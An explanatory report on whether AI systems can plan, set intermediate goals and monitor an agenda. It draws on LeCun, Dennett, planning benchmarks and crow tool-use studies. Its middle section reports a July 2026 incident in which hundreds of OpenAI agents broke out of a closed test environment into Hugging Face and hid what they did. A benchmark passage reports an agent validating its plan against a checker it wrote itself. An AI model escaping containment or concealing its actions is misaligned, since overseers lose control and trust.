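# Do current AI systems lack long-term strategy and the ability to monitor an agenda?

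## The claim and what it means

Pursuing a goal over time requires several abilities, including planning, remembering what remains to do and weighing the present against the future. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software and prove theorems, but some researchers and philosophers hold that they lack something many animals have. On this view, an AI system may be very good at solving a single problem and still fail to set intermediate goals, keep track of unfinished business or follow a strategy. Three notable statements of the view come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and a neuroscience essay about a mouse. They differ in date, in the machines they concern and in what they assert.

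### Who has made the claim

Dennett (2019) made the oldest of these statements in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an essay for WIRED. He held that machines did not yet have goals or strategies of their own. He was describing the pattern-finding systems of the 2010s, which learn from text and images that people have made. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, five days before the essay appeared. Dennett wanted engineers to build tools "rather like oracles", with no conscience and no fear of death, instead of conscious humanoid agents. He did not regard the lack of goals and strategies as a fault they should repair.

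LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made the comparison with animals while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In February 2024 he told a summit in Dubai that AI's cognitive abilities were less sophisticated than those of cats and dogs, according to Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon* (2024). Sissi Cao explained his reasoning that same week in an Observer article, which is quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). A house cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. The nearest equivalent in a large language model (LLM) is the parameter, a number that training adjusts. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly combined eight models of 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion. By this count the largest models were already as large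 as a cat's brain, yet a cat "can plan complex actions" and reason "much better than the biggest LLMs". LeCun concluded that size could not explain the shortfall and that something conceptual was missing.

Equal numbers of synapses and parameters need not mean equal capacity because, as Language Log pointed out, a synapse and the branching cells it joins are far more complicated than one parameter. The comparison therefore rests mainly on behaviour, but a cat and a chatbot have hardly any tasks in common. In the discussion below the post, the linguist Mark Liberman suggested that LeCun's real target was deep neural networks in general, including those that control robots. That would make the comparison fairer, since a robot and a cat can at least attempt the same jump.

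*NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay published by March 2025 in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, opens with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day, behaviour it describes as far more autonomous than that of our most sophisticated robots. The essay defines agency as "the ability to autonomously pursue goals over extended periods". It gives a system that could clean a house and one that could run a laboratory as examples of what nobody yet knew how to build. It also says that nobody could yet trust software built on language models to navigate the US National Institutes of Health website and submit a grant proposal.

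The argument about the mouse rests on an analogy with the history of computer vision. For decades researchers solved pieces of the problem of seeing, such as finding edges or inferring shape from shading, and expected the pieces to add up to a machine that could see, but they did not. The Transmitter applies the same reasoning to agency, arguing that engineers who combine modules for perception, planning and action should not count on robust goal-directed behaviour. The hard part may be getting one course of action out of several competing objectives, as when a hungry mouse also has to avoid the cat.

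Animals were already a familiar standard in this field. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match the behaviour of its living counterpart. LeCun was one of the paper's 27 authors.

### What LeCun has said in 2026

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he now has a commercial stake in the answer. He still compares machines with cats. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that no machine could do what a 10-year-old or a house cat does. But his criticism now also covers systems that act, not just chatbots. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports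 that he said on 1 April that "almost none" of the systems the industry calls agentic could predict the outcome of their actions. In Seoul on 12 October, he said this ability was required of any system that acts "in the real world or the digital world", according to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

His argument turns on what he calls a world model. This is a function that takes the present state of the world *s* and an imagined action *a* and returns the state *s′* that would follow:

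*s′ = f(s, a)*

A system with such a function can try out a sequence of actions without performing any of them. It predicts the state that the first action would produce, uses that state to predict the result of the second action, and continues through the sequence. It then keeps a sequence whose predicted final state meets the goal. LeCun considers this search to be planning. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that a language model has nothing to search through and simply produces the next token, a word or piece of a word. (Gamble's firm is an investor in AMI Labs.) He calls chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a very inefficient workaround. He also says that real planning is hierarchical. Someone planning a trip to Paris starts with the overall goal and refines it into subgoals, rather than starting with muscle movements.

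LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He grants that language models work well there because manipulating symbols is itself the substance of the reasoning. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he noted in Seoul that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training. This concession matters because a week of programming has intermediate goals, interruptions and loose ends like any other week of work. If AI systems can get through such a week, either they can handle an agenda in at least one domain or something outside the model is handling it for them.

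### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The chatbots of 2023 did little more than that. A person typed a question, the model wrote an answer, and nothing happened until the person typed again.

An agent is an AI model run in a loop, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. The software that runs the loop and supplies the tools and memory files is called the harness. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a removal firm. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a web browser and a calendar. The model replies with text that names a tool and how to use it, such as using the browser to search for firms in Leeds. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next step. The loop repeats until the model writes that the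 job is finished, or until the time or money runs out.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Running the model does not change its parameters, so anything about the job that falls outside the window is lost unless the harness stores it. Harnesses therefore compress old text into summaries, or let the model write notes to a file and read them later. A to-do list in such a file is the most obvious place to look for an agent's agenda, though there is a separate dispute over whether that agenda belongs to the model, the software or the user.

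Researchers measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 500 scheduling puzzles scored by the percentage a system solves. A benchmark is saturated when its tasks have become too easy to tell the best systems apart. A high score on a saturated benchmark shows that a system can do those tasks, but not which system would do better on harder ones.

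### Five terms and a house move

The abilities in dispute are easy to confuse because a competent adult uses them all at once. The example of someone who has to leave a flat in one city by 30 June and settle in another helps separate them.

A *plan* is a sequence of steps that someone chooses in advance to reach a goal. For example, a person moving house might plan to give notice, book a van, pack the books first and the kitchen last, and drive up on Saturday.

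An *intermediate goal*, or subgoal, is a state that someone seeks only because it helps to reach a further goal. For example, someone moving house wants a parking permit because the van has to park outside the new building, and no longer wants it if the building turns out to have a loading bay. Intermediate goals often lead away from the main goal for a time. The old flat, for instance, has to be cluttered with half-filled boxes before it can be emptied.

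The *agenda* is all the open goals and commitments, with their order, deadlines and conditions. On 20 June it might include the meter reading (on the last day, after the heating is off), the change of address (only once the new lease is signed), the landlord's inspection, and a tax return unrelated to the move but due the same week. The agenda combines items from several plans, and it changes daily even when the plans stay the same.

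*Agenda-monitoring* means checking the agenda against events and deciding what to start, resume, change or drop. On Thursday, the removal firm calls to postpone the move from Saturday to Monday. The permit is now for the wrong day, the friend who offered to help will be at work, and the keys are due back on Sunday. The original plan doesn't cover any of this, so the mover has to notice which open items depended on Saturday and leave the others alone. One part of the skill is *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something later, when the right time or event comes. The mover uses it when they remember, without a reminder, to read the meter on the way out.

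A *long-term strategy* is a lasting policy for trading present gains against later ones, and it guides many separate plans. Suppose the mover has decided to live in small, cheap flats for ten years to save for a house. That policy shaped the choice of the new flat. It will also shape the next move and decisions about cars and holidays, and it will last longer than any to-do list made during those years.

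A person can be good at long-term strategy and bad at monitoring an agenda, or the reverse. Some people write excellent plans and never look at them again. A professional organiser could keep track of every task in a client's house move and have no view about where the client should be living in ten years.

The separation also shows that the three statements concern different abilities. LeCun's world-model argument is mainly about plans and intermediate goals. He comes closer to agendas in a February 2025 talk, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he lists "consistent memory" and hierarchical planning among the things AI systems need. The essay in The Transmitter comes closest to agenda-monitoring, since it covers long time scales and competing objectives. Dennett wrote about strategies and about goals that a machine would have as its own. Evidence against one of these statements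 may not count against the others.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from its various supporters, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many animals set intermediate goals, monitor an agenda and follow long-term strategies.
2. Present AI systems do not.
3. The difference is one of kind and not of degree, so that larger models of the same sort will not remove it.
4. The lack shows in behaviour, as a recognisable pattern of failure.

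The first premise is less secure than the anecdotes suggest. A mouse can raid a pantry every night guided by hunger, a smell and a learned route, without keeping track of any open tasks. The Transmitter includes *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that follows chemical gradients, among its examples of purposeful behaviour. Following a gradient is goal-directed, but it requires no intermediate goals, since every step already leads towards the food. All animals have agency in that broad sense, so it does not show which of them have the particular abilities in the premise. Only experiments that rule out habit and present appetite can show that, for instance by making an animal choose a tool hours before it can use it, and they have to test one ability in one species at a time.

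Evidence on the second premise comes from benchmarks, records of long agent runs and incidents outside the laboratory. The lack of capable robots is weaker evidence than LeCun suggests, because a machine may fail to load a dishwasher when it cannot see or grip a wet glass, even if it knows what to do next. Software agents avoid this difficulty because they need no hands, but experts disagree about them. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be confined to a closed test environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed the leaky environment. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, emphasised that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had hidden what they did.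 According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton's general view is that an AI derives its own subgoals from the goals people give it. Both men think the original goal comes from people. But an attack coordinated by hundreds of agents has many steps that nobody spelled out for them, and a system without intermediate goals could hardly have supplied those steps. The incident is therefore evidence against a flat denial that AI systems set subgoals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can keep an agenda in order for a month.

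The useful evidence for the third premise is a trend. If the lack is one of degree, scores on suitable tasks should climb as models and harnesses improve. If it is one of kind, scores should level off well below what animals or people achieve, however much computing power developers add. LeCun holds that they will level off for language models, but not for machines in general, since he is trying to build one that plans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public exchange with LeCun in late 2025 in which Hassabis argued that brains and today's large AI models are both approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. His argument answers the claim that the ability is impossible for such models, but it does not show that current training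 methods will produce it.

Some philosophers consider the difference more fundamental than LeCun does. *Machine Intentions* reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker that machines cannot be original agents, because an original agent must be able to form intentions, forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines necessarily lack one. Johannes Jaeger, the guest on Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, locates the fundamental difference in judging which problems are relevant, which in this report's terms means deciding what belongs on the agenda. A test that left the choice of problems open might reveal Jaeger's difference, but it would not reveal Baker's, because on her premises even a machine that organised a thousand house moves without a mistake would have formed no intentions. Her argument therefore neither needs the fourth premise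 nor gains support from it.

Anyone who treats the gap as a practical matter needs the fourth premise. An agent with the gap would handle each step well but lose track of the plan between steps. It would write a good email to the removal firm and compare quotes correctly, then leave the permit booked for Saturday after the van had moved to Monday. It would fail to return to an interrupted job, or keep looking for a permit after learning about the loading bay. Its errors would increase with the number of open items, even if every item stayed easy. A failure is not evidence of the gap if one step was too hard for the agent or if its harness deleted the relevant message, but a user who sees only the missed deadline may be unable to tell these cases apart.

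### From the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026

LeCun compared a cat with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as most people then used them, in conversation. Such a chatbot had no occasion to monitor an agenda, because it could not act between messages and could learn of new events only from what the user typed. The original GPT-3.5 also had a context window of roughly 3,000 words, too small to hold the correspondence for a single house move. It is therefore not very surprising that such a system kept no agenda.

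An AI agent in 2026 has a loop, tools, stored notes and a much larger context window, and any of these might supply what the bare model lacked. Both the models and the systems built around them have changed since early 2024, so a claim about "AI" from that time has to be tested again, and it matters whether the test covers the model alone or the model with the software around it. The claim about grant proposals in The Transmitter, for example, can become outdated because it is about a specific task, and the first agent that reliably submits a proposal would refute it.

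LeCun's argument from world models does not go out of date in the same way, because it concerns how language models work, and most agents of 2026 are still built around one. If he is right, a better harness will only delay failures on tasks where an agent must predict what an action will do before taking it.

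## Finding a plan before acting

Planning is probably the easiest of the disputed abilities to test, because a computer can check a plan line by line. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues define planning, much as LeCun does, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest expected value.

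### Planning, habit and recall

Someone can choose a good action out of habit, without simulating anything, by repeating what worked before in the same or a similar situation. This is faster than planning but depends on past experience, whereas planning can handle a situation that has never come up.

Psychologists use an experiment called the two-step task to distinguish habit from planning. A person first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own pair of options but occasionally to the other symbol's pair, and choosing from that pair may win money. If someone picks the left symbol, unusually lands in the right symbol's pair, and wins, a person acting from habit would tend to pick left again because that choice was followed by a win, while a person who plans would tend to pick right because it usually leads to the pair where they won. Kuperwajs and colleagues report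 that people use a mixture of both. They add that the experiment can't fully separate the two, since some sophisticated forms of habit learning can produce the same choices as planning.

There is also evidence that animals simulate. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus represent locations. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the activity of these cells sweeps ahead along the possible paths, and the sweeps closely match the route the rat then takes. This supports the first premise of the argument better than the pantry raids do, but only for plans that cover a few metres.

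A third way to produce a correct sequence of actions is to remember one. A student who has memorised the solution to a puzzle can write it down without considering what any move does. A language model might do the same, since its training text contains many puzzles with their solutions. A correct answer to a familiar puzzle therefore does not show that the model can plan.

### A problem with three blocks

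Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, set out the simplest formal version of the task, known as classical planning. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, *add(a)*, and the facts it makes false, *del(a)*. If the preconditions hold in *s*, the action leads to a new state:

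*s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)*

This has the same form as LeCun's world model, except that a person has written out the whole function. A problem consists of the available actions, a start state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and all the goal facts are true in the final state.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

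| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
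| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and starting with either part causes trouble. Putting B on C first buries A under both blocks. If A is cleared and put on B first, it has to come off again before B can go onto C. Someone who simulates a few moves ahead sees both problems before moving a block.

Simulating every possible sequence of actions soon becomes impossible. With *K* options at each of *N* steps there are *K^N* sequences, so four options and ten steps give more than a million. Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Classical planners, programs that search for plans in such problems, use rules of thumb to decide which branches to explore first.

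### PlanBench and its disguised version

PlanBench gives language models such problems in plain English. Its most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. A program converts the model's answer into formal actions and accepts any valid plan. In one published example, GPT-4 passed with a plan that took six actions instead of four because it also took apart a stack that was not in the way.

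The "mystery" version changes the words in each problem but keeps the underlying structure. "Stack" might become "overcome", or a random string of letters and digits. Renaming helps to separate planning from recall because the preconditions and effects contain everything needed to find a plan. If "overcome" has the same preconditions and effects as "stack", the six steps above still solve the problem. A program that works only from the rules does equally well on both versions. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. A system that relies on having read about stacking blocks loses the words that link the renamed problem to what it has read.

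*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but no such model reached 5% on the mystery version. Telling GPT-4 which word stood for which raised its score only to 10%. Language models translate well, so a model that could plan from the rules should have improved far more with that information.

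That paper also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, then a week old, which was an early reasoning model (a language model trained to produce a long chain-of-thought). It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. With random strings for names, it still solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar gap in a second domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with disguised names. Recall of familiar wording therefore doesn't fully explain o1-preview's results, though its performance still depended heavily on the wording.

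It was also unreliable. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, its score fell to 23.6%. Of 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and gave a full but impossible plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost.

### Frontier models against classical planners

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, in five domains and found that none of the models planned robustly. They did well on simple tasks but struggled when they had to coordinate several resources.

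*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) came out that November with a harder and more careful comparison, which has since been updated with newer models. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The domains include running a lift, pushing boxes around a grid and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A validation program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the models again.

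| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the competition's winners under ordinary names and nearly matched the best of them when random strings replaced those names. The random strings do not completely rule out recall, because the model could still recognise some puzzles from the structure of their rules. It often named the original puzzle in its written reasoning, but only in four of the eight domains. With the names replaced, it solved a net seven fewer tasks both in those four domains and in the other four, so recognising the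 puzzle cannot account for much of its score.

Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on the tasks that involve coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. That method always works and needs almost no looking ahead, so a high Blocksworld score is weak evidence of search when any valid plan counts. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) makes the related criticism that counting solved tasks obscures how models reason and how good their plans are. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has no such shortcut, because a box in a corner may be stuck for good. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion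 Maidu solved 22.

The third premise now looks weak for planning in this narrow sense, because scores rose from zero to the level of the best classical planners in about three years instead of levelling off at a low level. LeCun's complaint that written reasoning is an inefficient substitute for search is better supported. The classical planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes on specialised chips. He could also reply that these problems consist of manipulating symbols, which he already accepts language models do well.

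### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

After o1 but before the results of Corrêa and colleagues, a team at Apple published a much more pessimistic study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least *2^n − 1* moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

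Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a size that varied by model. The same happened on the other puzzles. As the models neared that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a fundamental limit.

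Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The first of his two main objections was that the test demanded a complete list of moves. At about ten tokens per move, the list exceeds an output limit of 64,000 tokens at 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early, writing that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

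The second objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple team had scored models as failing when they didn't solve it.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion and had a good answer to the objection about output limits. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before a model could run out of space. Lawsen had already conceded that most models collapsed well below the theoretical limit, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged how much space they had, which could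 explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal one.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a short, well-known procedure gives every move, so a solver who knows it doesn't need to search. Producing the long list of moves mainly tests execution, where small errors accumulate. River crossing requires more search, and models mostly failed at just three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rarer on the web, which would mean that the models had relied on recall. This is their best evidence about planning, but it comes from models of early 2025. Failure at around 100 moves no longer looks like a fundamental limit, since GPT-5 has produced a valid 1,729-step plan for the lift puzzle.

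### Trips, purchases and satellites

Most everyday planning involves gathering information and satisfying many constraints at once. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best solution. In the travel tasks, an agent has to look up trains, hotels and opening hours, then produce a minute-by-minute itinerary within a budget. In the shopping tasks, it has to fill a cart, sometimes choosing a more expensive item because a coupon then lowers the total.

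The best model in the original study, GPT-5.2, got 44.6% of tasks completely right. On travel tasks, it earned 88.5% of the marks for feasibility, which cover eight aspects such as timing and costs, and met all of the traveller's personal requirements 83.3% of the time, but only 35.0% of its plans were right in every respect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to difficulty in combining correct actions into a coherent plan. However, independent errors would produce a similar gap. If a plan had a 0.885 probability of passing each of the eight aspects and a 0.833 probability of meeting the personal requirements, and these were independent, it would pass everything with a probability of *0.885^8 × 0.833*, or about 0.31.

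By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the *DeepPlanning* leaderboard with 58.9%. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on the parts of a trip, but it got 61.5% of trips completely right, so its mistakes must have fallen in fewer trips. GPT-5.2's score had risen to 48.2% because Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, had revised some shopping tasks and corrected errors in the answer key.

In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent must find the tools it needs as well as the facts. (A different group created the similarly named PlanBench.) The agent gets one of 327 retail queries and must search 1,665 tools for useful ones. A typical tool takes one piece of information, such as an order number, and returns another, such as the status of a refund. Every query needs at least five different tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of queries correctly and GPT-5.4 answered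 51.9%.

Liu and colleagues also broke some of the tools but always left at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Telling agents to keep going after a wrong answer raised most scores by less than five percentage points.

The failures in the undisturbed version resemble the pattern in the fourth premise. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed attempts, the agent made useful progress, then made an unhelpful call and never recovered. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed attempts, the agents had already found a tool that would have helped. They tended to use whatever they had found most recently. Forgetting explains only part of this, because a useful tool turned up again after 42.5% of these calls and the agents still often passed it over. Poor judgement about which tool to use next would look much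 the same as losing track of the task.

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents' plans for space missions with those from specialised solvers and published solutions, a comparison missing from both earlier sets of scores. The agents have two hours to read the mission files, write their own planning software and submit a plan, which a separate program checks and scores.

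| Task | Best agent | Best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating communication time (SatNet) | 69.45 | 61.59 |
| Designing a constellation that revisits targets often | 76.50 | 70.98 |
| Adding relay satellites | 64.91 | 61.79 |
| Selecting photographs (SPOT-5) | 61.92 | 60.92 |
| Scheduling Earth observations | 72.91 | 75.95 |
| Covering a region | 73.15 | 86.44 |
| Taking stereo images | 68.91 | 96.05 |

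The best agents beat the solvers on four of the seven tasks, came close on one and clearly lost on the two that depend most on geometry. The comparison is limited because each task has five cases, the solvers do not guarantee the best possible plan, and the best agent varies by task. GPT-5.4, the strongest agent overall, beat the solvers on three tasks.

Successful agents usually wrote a search program for the case in hand and corrected it whenever the official checker disagreed with it. The Apple team would presumably not count this, since they barred tools from their puzzles on the grounds that tools say nothing about a model's own reasoning. But the agent still has to decide what to search for, and some of the worst failures came at that point. In the stereo task Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred the wrong problem from the data files, wrote its own checker for that problem, and submitted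 a plan that passed its own check and failed the official one. (Unclear documentation caused some of the failures on this task.)

The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, so the scores may understate what agents can do now.

### One goal and no interruptions

In all these tests, the system receives one goal at the start and works only on that goal until it finishes. The Blocksworld problems and the Apple puzzles also supply every relevant fact, and nothing changes unless the solver changes it. Someone moving house, by contrast, may have to deal with calls from the removal firm, letters from the landlord and a tax return due the same week.

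*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists failures that single-step tests do not reveal, such as losing track of an earlier decision or declaring a half-finished job done. A model that writes one plan and stops has little chance to make either mistake.

PlanBench includes a replanning test, in which the model has to find a new plan after something unexpected happens. But the prompt includes the change, and the model still has only the goal to attend to. The mover is also told about the new moving day, but has to notice without being told that the parking permit is now for the wrong date. PlanBench-XL comes closer to this because some of its broken tools return nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna", with no error message, so the agent has to notice the problem itself. Of the three kinds of broken tool that Liu and colleagues compared,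 this kind did the most damage.

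## Setting intermediate goals

A system can pass most planning tests without aiming for any intermediate state. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to put every block on the table first, but this reveals little about whether it aimed for one state because a later state depended on it.

### Steps, goals and instructions

A step is an action, such as filling in a form, whereas an intermediate goal is a state, such as having a parking permit, that someone can usually reach in more than one way. This difference suggests a test, which is to see what someone does when a step fails. If the council's website is down, someone who wants the permit will phone the council, while someone who is only following a list of steps will be stuck.

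The test does not show where the goal came from. The mover may have worked out that the van would need a permit, or a friend may have mentioned it. AI developers often supply intermediate goals, as the friend might. In 2022, OpenAI trained a system to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft and rewarded it for each item it had to collect on the way, so the designers had chosen the intermediate goals. A language model can also pick up an intermediate goal from its training text. It may recommend a permit because thousands of moving guides do, which is useful but closer to recalling a goal than to discovering one.

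### Working backwards from a goal

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the classic method for finding intermediate goals in the late 1950s and built it into a program called the General Problem Solver. The method is means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action's preconditions don't hold yet, making them hold becomes a new goal, and the program treats that goal in the same way. Applied to the house move, it gives this chain:

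| Goal | Difference | Action that would remove it | What the action needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture in the new flat | The furniture is in another city | Bring it by van | A legal parking space |
| A legal parking space | There is no permit | Apply to the council | The van's registration number |
| The registration number | The mover doesn't know it | Phone the removal firm | Nothing |

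The mover then works up the table from the bottom, starting with the phone call. The call moves no furniture, so someone who judged each action by how much furniture it moved would never make the call. The method's weakness is that it handles one difference at a time, and removing one difference can bring back another, as happens with the three-block tower.

Hierarchical planning instead starts with the whole job. The planner divides it into large parts, such as ending the old tenancy, transporting the furniture and setting up the new flat, then divides each part again when its details start to matter. In May the mover needs to know that there will be a van, but not which box goes into it first.

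### Crows that use one tool to get another

Some of the best evidence that an animal sets intermediate goals comes from New Caledonian crows, which use stick tools in the wild. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave 14 wild-caught crows a problem with the same structure as the parking permit. A piece of meat lies on a platform inside a clear box, and the crow can release it only by dropping a stone. The crow has a stick, which it can use to pull a stone out of a tube and then carry the stone to the box. Another apparatus holds a second stick, which can't release the meat.

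A wooden screen separates the parts of the problem, so the crow can see only one at a time. It has a minute to look around before the experimenter puts out the first tool, and then it must choose from memory. A mirror-image version starts with a stone and requires the crow to fetch a stick. To pass, a crow must get at least 16 out of 20 trials right, which a crow guessing between the two apparatuses would do in about one of every 170 sets of 20 trials.

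| Problem | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stick to get a stone | 14 | 11 |
| Use a stone to get a stick | 14 | 4 |
| Both of these mixed with a "shortcut" | 8 | 4 |
| Same tool in both apparatuses, starting with a stick | 3 | 3 |
| Same tool in both apparatuses, starting with a stone | 3 | 1 |

However, the crows may have learned each stage separately. An animal can produce a long sequence without aiming at any later stage if finishing one stage puts it in front of the cue for the next. Psychologists call this chaining. In a 1984 experiment, pigeons that had separately learned to push a box and to climb on a box and peck a toy banana combined the two by pushing the box under the banana and climbing up. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) had already warned in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that a range of mechanisms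 could produce sequential tool use, though researchers often took it as a sign of planning.

The crows did have a lot of training. They had learned which tool works on which apparatus, and had practised choosing a tool for an apparatus they couldn't see. They made an average of 30.7 errors in the harder stage of that practice. But none of them had ever used one tool to get another, and the screen rules out the simplest kind of chaining, because the crow can't see the cue for the next stage when it makes its choice. For the eight crows tested in 2018, carrying a tool to an apparatus, looking and then turning away also counted as an error.

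The screen can't rule out learning during the experiment. In a run of stick trials, the crow always has to fetch the stone, so it could learn to do this without connecting the stone to the food. Gruber and colleagues therefore added "shortcut" trials, in which the crow starts with a stone, the food is on the platform, and the crow should use the stone immediately and ignore two hidden sticks. Four of the eight crows passed the mixed problem, after 25, 26, 39 and 69 trials, which again leaves time for learning. A crow that started with a stick also still had to fetch the stone every time. The result on the last problem in the table is less impressive than it looks. All three crows passed the stick version within their first 20 trials, but they already knew that sticks work in tubes, so they only had to remember where the tube was.

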